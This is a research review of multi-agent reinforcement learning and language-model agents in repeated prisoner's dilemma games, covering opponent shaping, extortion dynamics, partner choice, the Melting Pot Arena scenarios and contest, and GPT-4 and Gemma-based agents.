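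In the ordinary repeated game, Duque and colleagues' agents learned a strategy that, averaged over 10 seeds, resembled tit-for-tat. Lee and colleagues couldn't reproduce this result. They found no released code for the experiment and rebuilt it, but none of their six training runs passed their check. Since the original paper doesn't state its payoffs, the failure may come from a difference in set-up. In the Coin Game, Duque and colleagues report that their agents cooperated with copies of themselves and with an unconditional cooperator, and that a constant defector couldn't exploit them.

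The largest experiment with Advantage Alignment used Commons Harvest, a Melting Pot game in which seven players pick apples from six bushes. As in Harvest, greedy players can stop the apples from growing back. In each test, five copies of the trained agent played with two unfamiliar players that overharvest. Advantage Alignment averaged 1.63 on Melting Pot's normalised scale, and no other method exceeded 0.94. Training took 24 hours on one GPU.

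The score is from the best of 10 training runs, whereas Agapiou and colleagues' baselines are averages over their runs, so the true advantage is probably smaller. Commons Harvest also tests something different from an embodied prisoner's dilemma, because players don't meet in pairs and an agent can protect its income by keeping others away.

At β = 0.5, most runs produced agents that ate apples as fast as they could. At β = 1, which produced the winning score of 1.63, agents guarded a bush, zapped anyone who approached and picked its apples with moderate restraint. At β = 2, most agents moved between bushes and left some apples on each, which gave the group its highest total return but a lower test score.

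## Training agents against varied partners

Shaper and Advantage Alignment both need special training procedures. A Google team argues that agents can learn to cooperate from their own reward with less help, as long as they train with varied enough partners. According to the team, an agent that adapts to its partner gives that partner a reason to stop defecting and start extorting, and two agents that try to extort each other may end up cooperating.

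### From extortion to cooperation

Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, studied the ordinary repeated game with payoffs of 2, 1, 0 and −1. Each agent had only five parameters, which set its probability of cooperating in the first round and after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. With agents this simple, the researchers could calculate every gradient exactly. Their argument has three steps:

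1. A learning-aware agent trains on its total reward over the whole time that its partner is learning. With naive learners as partners, it learns to extort them, even if it starts out always defecting.
2. When two agents that have learned to extort train against each other, both become cooperative.
3. In a group that contains both kinds of agent, naive learners pull the learning-aware agents away from defection, and the learning-aware agents push one another from extortion to cooperation.

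An example shows why the second step is plausible. Suppose an extorter cooperates with probability 0.9 after both players cooperated, 0.5 after it cooperated and its partner defected, 0.4 after it defected and its partner cooperated, and 0 after both defected. Over a long match, it earns twice as much as its partner.

| Pair | Average payoffs |
|---|---|
| Two extorters | 0, 0 |
| Extorter and unconditional cooperator | 1.2, 0.6 |
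| Two unconditional cooperators | 1, 1 |

Two extorters end up in mutual defection because neither cooperates after a round in which both defected. If one of them switches to always cooperating, its own payoff rises from 0 to 0.6. Both players have this incentive, so training pushes both towards cooperation. The pair could conceivably settle on the unequal arrangement in the second row, but Meulemans and colleagues' agents learned at the same time and both became cooperative.

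Groups made up only of learning-aware agents never escaped mutual defection. No agent in such a group sees a partner learn, so none can learn from experience that rewarding cooperation would produce more of it. When naive learners are added, always defecting is no longer an equilibrium. The gradient for an agent that always defects then changes only one parameter. It raises the probability that the agent cooperates after it defected and its partner cooperated, which is a first step towards reciprocity.

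The argument also explains an odd result with LOLA, the method that anticipates a partner's next updates. Two LOLA agents cooperated when they looked a few updates ahead but earned little when they looked 20 ahead. One of the agents trained with the longer lookahead extorted a new naive learner that trained against it, so these agents hadn't become unconditional defectors. Meulemans and colleagues think that after 20 updates the simulated partner no longer resembles the real one, so LOLA learns only to extort. Adding the ordinary gradient against the real partner improved the agents' returns.

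### Neural networks and a small spatial game

Meulemans and colleagues then trained recurrent networks, using a method called COALA-PG. As in Shaper's training, a naive partner learns from many copies of the game at once, so an action in one copy affects later play in every copy. With B copies, COALA-PG therefore credits each action with

(1/B) × (reward still to come in this copy's current episode + reward in all B copies in later episodes).

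They say M-FOS leaves out the factor of 1/B for the current episode. With the 16 copies they used in the prisoner's dilemma, this omission gives immediate reward 16 times too much weight.

Each run consisted of 20 episodes of 10 rounds. Four learning-aware agents met naive learners 75% of the time and one another the rest of the time, without knowing which kind of partner they faced. COALA-PG agents cooperated with one another and extorted the naive learners. Agents that used the M-FOS rule defected, and so did COALA-PG agents when there were no naive learners in the group. In a separate experiment with only naive partners, defection was low at first, but the COALA-PG agents defected towards the end of the run to exploit their partners' cooperation.

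The spatial test was CleanUp-lite, the two-player river-cleaning game that Morri and colleagues also used. COALA-PG agents got naive partners to zap less and do more of the cleaning, but those partners still earned more than they did with agents trained by other methods. When COALA-PG agents played one another, they zapped less and shared the cleaning more evenly than the other agents did. These results come from five seeds.

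CleanUp-lite shows that the method can work when cooperation takes many steps, but it is much easier than an embodied prisoner's dilemma in that both players see the whole grid, so neither can hide what it is doing. The naive learners in the mixed group started as copies of the learning-aware agents, because learning the game from scratch would have taken too many episodes.

### Replacing naive learners with random strategies

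Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, dropped the separate naive learners. Their agents use memory to adapt to a partner during an episode while their weights stay fixed, which is called in-context learning. Such an agent can be both the naive learner, within an episode, and the extorter, as training changes its weights over many episodes.

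Each match lasted 100 rounds, with the same payoffs of 2, 1, 0 and −1. An agent played half its matches against another learning agent and half against a fixed strategy with five cooperation probabilities, each drawn at random between 0 and 1. The agent received no label identifying its partner.

The researchers tried two training methods. A2C is a standard actor-critic method. The other, Predictive Policy Improvement (PPI), trains a network to predict the next action, observation and reward. Before each move, the agent uses this network to simulate the next 15 rounds and estimate the value Q of each action. It then chooses with probabilities proportional to

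predicted probability of the action × exp(βQ), with β = 0.01.

The network first learned from 200,000 matches between random strategies. The researchers then ran 30 phases of 20,000 matches each, and after each phase they retrained the network on all the matches so far. Behaviour changes gradually because if one action looks 10 points better than the other, its odds rise by only about 10%.

| Training partners | Partner's identity | Result for both methods |
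|---|---|---|
| Learners and random strategies | Hidden | Cooperation |
| Learners and random strategies | Revealed | Mutual defection |
| Another learner only | Hidden | Mutual defection |

The results are averages over ten seeds. Weis and colleagues plot cooperation as curves but don't state a final rate, which makes their results hard to compare with those of other methods.

When identities were revealed, the agent received its partner's exact probabilities at the start of the match if the partner was a random strategy, or a row of zeros if it was a learner. In the last condition, PPI also lost its early training on random strategies, so its result could reflect either change or both. The A2C result is clearer evidence that the varied partners mattered.

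### The staged experiments

Weis and colleagues also tested the steps of the mechanism separately.

The researchers first trained an agent only against random strategies. It learned to work out how a partner played and adjust within the match. They then froze this agent's weights and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned to take the larger share of the reward, which the researchers call extortion.

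The label fits A2C better than PPI. The new A2C agent earned about 1.25 a round, more than the 1 that mutual cooperation pays. With these payoffs, its partner could have earned at most 0.5. The new PPI agent took a larger share than its partner but earned only about 0.9, less than mutual cooperation pays. Weis and colleagues suspect that the A2C agent had found a complicated trick that worked against that particular frozen partner.

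Finally, they trained two of these extorters against each other, using five seeds. The PPI agents became cooperative. The A2C agents also moved towards cooperation, but with some seeds they later fell back into mutual defection. A2C agents did reach cooperation in the mixed pool, so the random strategies may help to stabilise it.

### Is extortion really the cause?

The random strategies probably didn't simply teach the agents to cooperate, because few of those strategies reward cooperation. Over a long match with these payoffs, always cooperating earns more than always defecting against only about 7% of them. Consistent with this, Weis and colleagues' agents defected often against random strategies that didn't behave like tit-for-tat.

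Another explanation, which is harder to rule out, is that the agents reach cooperation without extorting each other. An agent that can't tell a learner from a random strategy resembling tit-for-tat might try cooperating and continue if its partner reciprocates, so two such agents could end up cooperating. Revealing identities would also destroy this cooperation, so the ablation is consistent with both explanations. The final staged experiment shows that extorters can become cooperators, but its agents were extorters from the start.

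The best evidence for extortion comes from early in mixed training, when both learners began a match by trying to extort each other and then cooperated more. A stronger test would be to save the agents at regular intervals and train a new extorter against each saved version. If extortion leads to cooperation, the agents should become easy to extort before they start cooperating with one another.

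Any cooperation that agents learn by training against varied partners would be selective, because an agent that has learned to find best replies will probably defect against an unconditional cooperator.

### What the spatial game would change

Both teams studied the prisoner's dilemma only in its ordinary matrix form. In the spatial game, scripted partners and learning agents often move differently, and an agent may be able to use this difference to identify its partner before they meet. Identity labels led to defection in Weis and colleagues' experiment, so an experimenter should give the scripted partners movements similar to the learners'.

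Feedback is also slower in spatial environments. Weis and colleagues' A2C agents had a discount factor of 0.99 per round. If encounters were 40 steps apart, an agent would need a discount factor of about 0.99975 per step to match that. PPI would have to simulate 600 steps of images to look 15 encounters ahead. Its 30 phases contained 60 million rounds, which would take 2.4 billion steps.

Fewer encounters make it harder to identify a partner's strategy. If the four possible outcomes are equally common, 100 rounds give an agent about 25 observations of how its partner responds to each, so the standard error of each estimated probability is at most 0.10. With 50 encounters, the maximum rises to 0.14 even if the agent knows exactly what its partner held, and the estimates will be less accurate if it has to infer this.

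An experiment in the spatial game would need to show several things:

1. Agents trained with mixed partners mostly hold green resources when they meet one another. The same agents defect if they train only with other learners, or if they receive identity labels.
2. With its weights frozen, an agent shifts towards red over several encounters with a defector, and towards green with a tit-for-tat player.
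3. A new agent trained against the frozen one earns more per encounter than mutual cooperation pays, while the frozen agent keeps collecting green.
4. Two of these extorters become more cooperative when they train together.
5. After a forced defection, a trained agent retaliates and later returns to cooperation.

The first result alone would show that varied partners help. The next three are needed to support the extortion mechanism, and the last tests for reciprocity.

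### Adapting to unfamiliar partners in Melting Pot

Other researchers have trained agents with varied partners in Melting Pot, but for a different purpose. *Generalizable Agent Modeling for Agent Collaboration-Competition Adaptation with Multi-Retrieval and Dynamic Generation* presents a method called MRDG, which adjusts part of an agent's network to suit its current partners:

1. The agent trains with partners drawn from a growing pool of saved policies, and a memory stores what those partners saw and did.
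2. During play, the agent searches this memory for situations similar to its own and retrieves each partner's most common action.
3. A second network, called a hypernetwork, turns the retrieved actions into weights for the agent's policy network.

A "viewpoint alignment" module translates the partners' observations into the agent's perspective so that it can compare them with its own.

The researchers trained each agent for 500 million frames on four seeds. The table gives average rewards in the eight-player prisoner's dilemma for MRDG, versions of it with one part removed, and three earlier methods for handling unfamiliar partners.

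| Method | Reward |
|---|---|
| MRDG | 12.3 ± 0.56 |
| Without codes for partners' positions in the group | 11.9 ± 0.77 |
| Without the policy pool | 10.2 ± 1.67 |
| Without viewpoint alignment | 9.23 ± 1.86 |
| Without the hypernetwork | 6.65 ± 2.65 |
| RPM | 9.8 ± 1.37 |
| CSP | 6.1 ± 0.78 |
| ODITS | 5.6 ± 2.07 |

The hypernetwork clearly made a difference. The evidence that the pool helped is weaker, since removing it lowered the score by 2.1 points with a standard error of about 0.9.

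A reward of 12.3 doesn't show whether the agents cooperated, because at the full payoffs a player could earn about 12 points from either four encounters of mutual cooperation or twelve of mutual defection. It is also unclear whether the agents had already trained on the game used in the test. One passage of the paper describes training on all six Melting Pot games, while another describes training on five and testing on the sixth.

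MRDG's designers want an agent to earn as much as possible with partners whose policies are fixed during the test, whereas Weis and colleagues want to know whether self-interested learners come to cooperate with one another. In addition, MRDG's formal objective is the team's total reward, which would remove the dilemma. Even a much higher score on MRDG would therefore be weak evidence about whether mutual extortion leads to cooperation.

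### Choosing the training partners

Meulemans and colleagues used 75% naive learners, and Weis and colleagues used 50% random strategies. Both proportions are reasonable starting points, but neither is known to be the best. An experimenter should try several proportions, including a control with no varied partners.

The right mix of partners depends on the purpose. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, always cooperating earns more than always defecting against only about 11% of random strategies. Someone who wants a capable agent should therefore add partners that reward cooperation, such as tit-for-tat players with different degrees of forgiveness, along with cooperators, defectors and grim-trigger players. Someone testing the extortion mechanism should be more cautious about adding these partners, because agents could learn reciprocity directly from them.

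Partners should also differ in speed, skill and how much they collect before firing. Each rule should appear with several styles of movement, and each style with several rules. Otherwise the agent can learn to identify a partner's rule from its movements and ignore what the partner does at encounters.

### Keeping the test separate

To make test partners unfamiliar, it is better to hold out whole rules and whole movement networks from training, since new random seeds aren't enough. For example, an agent could train with one-strike and three-strike grim-trigger players and then face a two-strike player in the test.

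The experimenter needs a third set of partners for choosing settings and deciding when to stop training. Using the test partners for these decisions would tailor the agent to those partners, even if it never trained with them. For the same reason, Meulemans and colleagues chose their settings using three seeds and reported results from five new ones.

An agent may still have memorised its training partners, and a few changes to a familiar partner can reveal this:

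| Change | Agent that adapts | Agent that has memorised |
|---|---|---|
| Same rule, new style of movement | Earns about as much | Earns much less |
| Familiar movement, new rule | Adjusts after a few encounters | Plays as it did against the old rule |
| Partner switches rules during an episode | Changes its play | Carries on as before |
| Tester clears the agent's memory during an episode | Takes several encounters to readjust | Resumes its old play once it sees the partner move |

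A lower return in the first test could also mean that the new partner is slower or collects fewer resources. To check this, the tester can pair a scripted tit-for-tat player with each version of the partner. If the scripted player's return falls by a similar amount, the trained agent probably hasn't memorised anything.

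## Eight players who choose whom to meet

In the two-player game, a player who defects faces the same partner again about 40 steps later. Melting Pot's eight-player version, "Prisoners Dilemma in the matrix: Arena", has the same payoffs, starting inventory and random ending, but the next partner is usually a different player. Players still meet in pairs, and a player chooses its partner by approaching another player and firing the beam. Both then leave the map for 50 steps, compared with 5 in the two-player game.

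To reciprocate, an agent now has to recognise a particular player and remember what that player did, often through several encounters with others. Recognition is probably possible. Agapiou and colleagues note that players in another eight-player game, Pure Coordination, can't identify one another because they all look the same, which suggests that players in the prisoner's dilemma look different. A tester can check whether an agent uses these differences by swapping two players' appearances while both are off the map. If the agent then punishes the wrong player, it recognises individuals by how they look.

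### Why one partner's punishment comes too late

Suppose a player needs 20 steps to collect resources and find a partner. With the 50 steps it spends off the map, it has an encounter every 70 steps, or about 28 in an average episode. If it meets the seven other players in turn, it meets each one every 490 steps.

At a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a payoff 490 steps away keeps only 0.7% of its value. Grim trigger can sustain cooperation only if that share is at least 50%, and tit-for-tat only if it is at least 67%, so the threat of punishment by one partner can't deter a learner with this discount factor from defecting. Meeting partners in random order helps a little, because the learner sometimes meets the same partner twice in a row.

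| Who retaliates | Value of the next punishment at 0.99 per step | At 0.999 per step |
|---|---|---|
| The victim, who returns every seventh encounter | 0.007 | 0.61 |
| The victim, if partners meet in random order | 0.12 | 0.66 |
| Whoever the defector meets next | 0.49 | 0.93 |

Raising the discount factor to 0.999 doesn't fully solve the problem. After step 1,000, an episode has only about a 60% chance of lasting another 490 steps, so tit-for-tat between two individuals would fail at full payoffs even if the learner didn't discount.

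Retaliation by the whole group comes much sooner. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, the discount factor over the wait for retaliation is almost exactly at the grim-trigger threshold, which is 0.50 at full payoffs and 0.48 for players who collect five resources each. But the other players need a way to learn of the defection, since only the two players in an encounter receive its payoffs.

A player that sees another collecting red can stay away from it. The defector then loses time in the current cycle looking for a partner, so the penalty doesn't depend on the distant future. This protection is incomplete because the avoiding player also loses time keeping out of range of the beam.

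Agents that train together might also develop a norm, such as collecting red whenever a nearby player does so. Following this norm requires no memory of individuals because agents respond to behaviour that everyone nearby can see. A tester could easily mistake it for personal retaliation, so they should check whether an agent treats a known defector who is collecting green differently from other players collecting green.

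### The six Arena scenarios

Agapiou and colleagues call a test "resident mode" when the focal agents are in the majority and "visitor mode" when they are in the minority.

| Scenario | Focal agents | Scripted players | Main test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 7 unconditional cooperators | Whether the agent exploits them |
| 1 | 7 | 1 unconditional cooperator | Whether the focal agents cooperate with one another |
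| 2 | 6 | 2 unconditional defectors | Whether they keep cooperating and stop defectors from exploiting them |
| 3 | 1 | 7 one-strike grim-trigger players | Whether the agent refrains from defecting |
| 4 | 1 | 7 two-strike grim-trigger players | The same, with more room for mistakes |
| 5 | 3 | 5 grim-trigger players with one to three strikes | Whether the agents cooperate with a mixed group and with one another |

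In scenario 0, the seven cooperators often use up the green resources. Agapiou and colleagues point out that the shortage shows the visitor that nobody is defecting, but also makes it hard to score well by cooperating. A visitor that collects red resources may be exploiting its partners or may have found no green ones.

Scenario 1 provides little evidence about how agents treat the visitor, because if meetings are random, a focal agent meets the visitor in only one of every seven encounters.

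Scenario 2 is the best test of whether agents treat individuals differently, but the agents' return measures this poorly. The table assumes full commitment and random meetings, except in the last row.

| Focal agents' behaviour | Their reward per encounter | Defectors' reward per encounter |
|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 1 | 1 |
| Always cooperate | 2.14 | 4.43 |
| Cooperate with one another, defect against the visitors | 2.43 | 1 |
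| Cooperate with one another, avoid the visitors | 3 | 1, and only from each other |

Recognising the defectors raises the focal agents' reward by just 0.29 compared with cooperating indiscriminately. The defectors' reward falls from 4.43 to 1, so it is much better evidence of whether the focal agents recognise them. Agapiou and colleagues suggest that the focal agents should probably cooperate first and then defect only against players who have defected against them.

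In scenario 3, once someone defects against a grim-trigger player, it defects against everyone, including players who have always cooperated. If the visitor defects once, its victim will defect against another scripted player, which then starts defecting too. The number of defectors can double each time the players pair up, so all seven scripted players could be defecting after three more rounds of encounters.

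If all eight players pair up at random every 70 steps, a visitor that always defects earns about 40 points over 28 encounters, while one that always cooperates earns 84. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, the ranking reverses because the early gains from defecting count for much more. Over an indefinitely long episode, always defecting is worth 8.4 and always cooperating 5.9. An agent trained at 0.99 could therefore learn the right behaviour for its training objective and still do badly on the test, which counts every point equally. At 0.999, always cooperating is worth 44 and always defecting 25.

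In scenario 4, a visitor that recognises all seven players could defect once against each and cooperate from then on. It would earn 98 points without provoking retaliation. Scenario 5 makes this riskier, because the visitor doesn't know how many strikes each player allows and the other two focal agents may already have used some of them.

### Learning to choose a partner

Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi (2019), in *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems*, studied partner choice without a map or resources. In each round, every agent picks another, which can't refuse, and the two play one prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0. Before choosing, an agent sees each other agent's last move.

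Each agent has two small neural networks trained by Q-learning, one to choose partners and one to choose whether to cooperate. The second network's only input is the partner's last move, so apart from random exploration an agent can follow only four strategies: always cooperate, always defect, copy the partner's last move, or do the opposite. The agents receive no reward beyond the game's payoffs, and their discount factor is 0.99 per action.

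With random pairing, the agents quickly learned to defect and never stopped. When they could choose their partners, their behaviour changed in stages, averaged over 14 runs:

1. At first, the agents hadn't learned to choose well, so cooperating brought no extra partners and nearly everyone defected.
2. From about episode 2,500, agents became better at finding cooperators, but mainly used this ability to exploit them.
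3. From about episode 5,000, exploitation fell as more agents learned to defect against partners that had just defected. By episode 10,000, mutual cooperation was the most common outcome, and 90% of the agents that others chose had cooperated in their last game.
4. After about 15,000 episodes, cooperation was stable and most agents copied their partner's last move.

When agents explored more, trying random actions more often, the group moved through the stages faster but cooperated less at the end. With too little exploration, the agents never reached cooperation, even in twice as many episodes.

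Anastassacos and colleagues call the final strategy tit-for-tat, but it differs from the strategy of that name in the two-player game. An agent sees its partner's last move, which may have been against someone else, so it responds to the partner's reputation. The next player to meet a defector can punish it, so punishment doesn't have to wait for the same two players to meet again.

A reputation based on one move also penalises agents that punish defectors. Suppose an agent defects against a known defector and earns 1 instead of 0. The other agents now see a defection on its record, so fewer of them choose it, and a partner that copies its last move will defect against it. If it cooperates with that partner, it earns 0 instead of 3. Unconditional cooperators avoid this penalty but still benefit when others punish defectors, and they earned more than the punishers during the third stage. Cooperation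 still appears to depend on the punishers, since without them defectors could exploit the cooperators freely.

This is good evidence that self-interested learners can come to cooperate when they choose their partners, but the experiment gave the agents an accurate, public record of everyone's last move, which players in the Arena lack. An Arena player would have to work out others' moves from what it saw them collect, and might have to walk past a nearby defector to reach a distant cooperator.

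### The 2023 Melting Pot contest

The Arena game was part of the public contest described earlier, which attracted more than 600 participants, according to Trivedi and colleagues. Seventy-three teams submitted agents in the development phase, which used 22 public tests, including the six scenarios above. In the final evaluation, eight of the 23 remaining teams scored above the best published baseline across the four games.

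In a ten-day practice phase, the organisers scored entries on 12 of the 51 final scenarios and let the teams revise their agents in response, though the teams couldn't see the partners' code.

The leading teams approached the prisoner's dilemma in very different ways:

| Team | Method | Strategy in the Arena game |
|---|---|---|
| Marlshmallows | Hand-written rules | Collects at least two resources of one colour, preferring red, then meets the nearest player |
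| rookie | Neural network with hand-written strategies | Makes each agent a cooperator or defector from the start, and stops defectors from starting encounters |
| Tess-v1 | PPO with changed rewards | Rewards collecting green and cooperative encounters |
| monkey_king | Hand-written rules | Collects five resources and cooperates, but switches permanently to red after five defections |
| MeltingTeam | Actor-critic learning with changed payoffs | Cooperates with everyone |

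The rules that the *Appendix for the Melting Pot Contest 2023 Report* gives for Marlshmallows, the overall winner, don't depend on what a partner did before. An agent that collects two red resources has a defect share of 0.75. When it meets a partner that has collected five green ones, it earns 3.96 and the partner earns 0.93. Two copies of the agent would earn only 1.69 each, compared with 2.69 if both had collected two green resources. This probably helps explain the winning entry's poor result in this game.

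MeltingTeam wanted its agents to cooperate with one another and defect against strangers, but found it too difficult to distinguish teammates from strangers using the images. It instead rewarded agents with 3 for mutual cooperation and 0 for any other outcome, which removes the dilemma from training. It also penalised agents for taking more than one resource, to leave enough for everyone.

Tess-v1 used a discount factor of 0.95 because agents spend a long time off the map after an encounter. At that rate, a payoff 70 steps away counts for less than 3% of its value, so a future partner's response has almost no effect on what the agent learns. The extra reward of 30 for a cooperative encounter gives the agent a much stronger reason to cooperate, whatever its partner does.

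Only monkey_king's strategy clearly responds to partners' defections, and it doesn't distinguish between individuals. If it counts defections by all players, the agent would reach the limit of five after about 18 random encounters in scenario 2. It would then defect against its teammates as well, which could push them to the limit too.

All eight entries that Trivedi and colleagues analysed in detail had low estimated ability in the prisoner's dilemma. But the contest is weak evidence about whether agents can learn reciprocity in the Arena, because most of these teams built in a fixed strategy or rewarded unconditional cooperation.

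### Looking behind the contest scores

Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the high score*, reanalysed the results to estimate which social abilities each entry had. The contest organisers had labelled every scenario with the abilities it seemed to require, such as reciprocity or forgiveness. The researchers removed duplicate labels and kept seven that were associated with lower scores.

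Their model predicts an entry's score by multiplying seven numbers together. If a scenario requires an ability, the model uses the entry's estimated level of that ability. Otherwise it uses the entry's "base chance", which represents its performance when that requirement is absent. Calculating the predictions for two entries shows why an overall ranking can mislead:

| Entry | Estimated reciprocity | Base chance | Predicted score with no requirements | Predicted score if only reciprocity is required |
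|---|---|---|---|---|
| One from the winning team | 0.42 | 0.84 | 0.29 | 0.14 |
| One from team 4 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.23 | 0.23 |

The winning team's entry does better than the other entry when a scenario requires none of the seven abilities, but its predicted score halves when reciprocity is required, while the other entry's score hardly changes. A contest with more scenarios that require reciprocity could therefore have ranked them differently.

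Tešić and colleagues found that high-scoring entries generally had a higher base chance, and suggest that leading teams gained much of their advantage in scenarios that didn't reward social abilities. Part of this pattern comes from the model itself, because most scenarios have few of the labels, so the base chance appears several times in most predictions and tends to be high for any entry with a high average. The differences in estimated reciprocity are more informative, but they come from scores across all four games. The researchers didn't examine whether agents changed their behaviour after a partner cooperated or defected, and their model doesn't separate social ability from skill at a particular game.

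The contest data also can't isolate partner choice. The organisers applied the "partner choice" label to exactly the same scenarios as "ostracism" and "time pressure", so an entry that does badly in them may choose poor partners or may be slow. A tester could measure partner choice by placing two scripted players at equal distances from the agent and randomly assigning one to collect red and the other green. If the agent can see both and consistently approaches the one collecting green, it is choosing partners by their behaviour. Whether it then collects green or red itself shows whether it wanted a partner to cooperate with or to exploit.

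## Language-model agents in the repeated game

Most of the agents described so far started with no knowledge of the game and learned from its rewards. A language model can play without practice if a program describes the game in words and converts the model's answers into moves. But the text it was trained on contains a great deal about the prisoner's dilemma, so a test of reciprocity does not measure the same thing in a language model as in an agent that learned only by playing.

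### From picture to text, and from text to moves

Cross, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothetical Minds*, built an agent around GPT-4 and tested it in Melting Pot's two-player prisoner's dilemma. It works in a cycle:

1. A program cuts the picture into small squares, compares each with hand-labelled examples, and lists the coordinates of everything in view. It adds the agent's inventory and a record of where and when the agent last saw each resource.
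2. After each encounter, GPT-4 guesses the partner's strategy and chooses a target inventory, such as six green resources.
3. GPT-4 breaks this target into a few instructions, usually three to six, such as moving to a coordinate or firing at the partner.
4. A pathfinding program turns the instructions into individual steps, avoiding unwanted resources where it can.

The designers of the GPT-4 agent supply the perception and movement skills that a reinforcement-learning agent has to learn. GPT-4's weights don't change during play, so anything the agent finds out about its partner has to be in the model's input text.

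### Guessing the partner's strategy

Since the partner's inventory is hidden, GPT-4 first estimates it from the agent's own inventory and reward. It then writes a hypothesis about the partner, for example that it copies the agent's last move, and predicts whether the partner will mostly cooperate or mostly defect next time. Each hypothesis has a value V, which starts at 0 and changes after every prediction:

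V ← V + 0.3(r − V), where r is 1 for a correct prediction and −1 for a wrong one.

The value of a hypothesis that always predicts correctly rises to 0.30, 0.51, 0.66 and then 0.76 over its first four predictions. The agent accepts a hypothesis and stops generating alternatives when its value exceeds 0.7, so acceptance takes four correct predictions in a row. One wrong prediction lowers even the maximum value of 1 to 0.4, and the agent starts generating alternatives again. Until it accepts a hypothesis, the agent plans with its latest one and gives GPT-4 up to five of the best earlier ones to revise.

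The values can only separate hypotheses that make different predictions, so the agent can't tell an unconditional cooperator from a tit-for-tat or grim-trigger player without risking a defection.

### Results in the ten scenarios

Cross and colleagues compared Hypothetical Minds with three simpler language-model agents. ReAct reasons in text before it acts, Reflexion also reviews how each plan turned out, and PlanReAct makes a high-level plan but forms no hypotheses about its partner. The researchers also trained PPO agents for 100 million steps and took scores for OPRE, a reinforcement-learning baseline, from Agapiou and colleagues. The table shows average returns, with five episodes for each language-model agent.

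| Partner | Hypothetical Minds | Reflexion | ReAct | PlanReAct | PPO | OPRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperator or defector | 40.6 | 44.5 | 57.9 | 37.0 | 20.7 | 67.2 |
| Cooperator | 78.7 | 87.2 | 77.3 | 78.8 | 40.0 | 102.5 |
| Defector | 21.9 | 22.1 | 24.0 | 22.5 | 9.1 | 34.5 |
| Grim trigger, one strike | 31.6 | 28.8 | 29.2 | 25.2 | 13.0 | 36.3 |
| Grim trigger, two strikes | 27.8 | 29.3 | 30.7 | 28.0 | 16.5 | 38.1 |
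| Tit-for-tat | 52.5 | 33.9 | 35.8 | 42.2 | 15.4 | 37.4 |
| Tit-for-tat with noise | 46.7 | 40.3 | 41.9 | 42.0 | 17.3 | 47.8 |
| Cooperates, then defects | 20.9 | 25.1 | 28.4 | 24.9 | 8.8 | 38.3 |
| Defects until punished, then tit-for-tat | 42.1 | 31.0 | 30.1 | 36.8 | 8.1 | 38.7 |
| The same, with noise | 45.3 | 34.7 | 36.6 | 40.6 | 15.1 | 46.7 |

Hypothetical Minds earned an average of 40.8 over all ten scenarios, compared with 39.2 for ReAct and 48.8 for OPRE. It clearly outperformed the other language-model agents when the partner played some form of tit-for-tat. Cross and colleagues report that it punished and then forgave partners that began by defecting, while the simpler agents often fell into cycles of alternating defection. They also write that Hypothetical Minds beat every other agent with the noisy tit-for-tat partner, but OPRE scored slightly higher in their own figures.

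OPRE probably defected against everyone, so its higher average isn't a sign of better cooperation. It earned 2.97 times as much from the cooperator as from the defector. An agent that always collects five red resources would earn 2.95 times as much (4.16 compared with 1.41 per encounter) if its partners also collected five. Against tit-for-tat or one-strike grim trigger, such an agent would exploit its partner once and then settle into mutual defection, earning about 37 in total. OPRE earned 37.4 and 36.3. Cross and colleagues also point out that OPRE may collect resources more efficiently than their own agent, which often crossed the map for resources it could have found nearby.

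Hypothetical Minds was probably not a simple reciprocator either. An agent that never defects first should earn about the same with tit-for-tat as with grim trigger, but this one earned 52.5 with tit-for-tat and 31.6 with grim trigger. It must often have set off the grim trigger, perhaps by testing its partner or by picking up red resources that the pathfinder couldn't avoid. Its 78.7 points with the cooperator also suggest that it sometimes exploited its partner. At 2.84 points per encounter, it would have needed 28 encounters to earn that much by cooperating, more than the 25 or so that OPRE's returns imply. The inventories at each encounter would show which explanation is right.

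These results are now mainly of historical interest. The GPT-4 version dates from November 2023, and replacing it with GPT-3.5 or Llama 3 lowered the scores, so the results are a poor guide to how models from 2025 or 2026 would play. Repeating the test could show whether newer models still need so much help with perception and planning.

### Shaping another language model

Hypothetical Minds adapts to its partner without training. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) used reinforcement learning to train one language model to influence a second while the second was also learning. Both were copies of Gemma 2, a small model with 2 billion parameters, and they played the ordinary repeated game with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0.

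ShapeLLM adapts M-FOS and Shaper to language models. It puts a running count of past outcomes in the prompt, which replaces the recurrent memory that Shaper carries from one episode to the next. A trial consists of five 20-round episodes, played in five parallel games. The partner, a naive learner, sees only the last round. As in Shaper's training, the partner updates by PPO after each episode, while the shaper updates only between trials.

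The table shows average payoffs per round after training, over five seeds for each pair with a shaper.

| Pair | First player | Partner |
|---|---|---|
| Two naive learners | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Naive learner that also sees counts for the current episode, and naive learner | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Shaper and naive learner | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| The same, with the payoffs laid out as a table | 3.50 | 0.53 |
| Shaper with a bonus for mutual cooperation, and naive learner | 5.88 | 2.86 |

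The third row shows almost complete exploitation. The figures fit a shaper that defects in about 97% of rounds while its partner almost always cooperates. The partner would have earned more by always defecting, as would Shaper's partner in the ordinary game.

During training, the shaper first cut its cooperation sharply, then held it steady while the partner kept cooperating, and finally reduced it further. By then, the partner may have defected too rarely to learn that defection earned a higher reward. A related experiment makes this plausible, because when both models started out cooperating almost every time, they continued to do so in some runs until the researchers added a reward for exploration. An experimenter could test this explanation by freezing the shaper and continuing to train the partner with a similar exploration reward.

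In the cooperative variant, Garcia Segura and colleagues raised the shaper's payoff for mutual cooperation from 3 to 6 and left the partner's payoffs unchanged. Both players then cooperated nearly all the time. The shaper no longer faced a dilemma, since against a cooperator it got 6 for cooperating and 4 for defecting. The result shows that a shaper whose payoffs favor mutual cooperation can get it from a partner whose payoffs still favor defection, but not that a shaper would choose cooperation under the original payoffs. They also tried rewarding the shaper with the sum of both payoffs, but this moved the equilibrium to one where the shaper cooperates and its partner defects.

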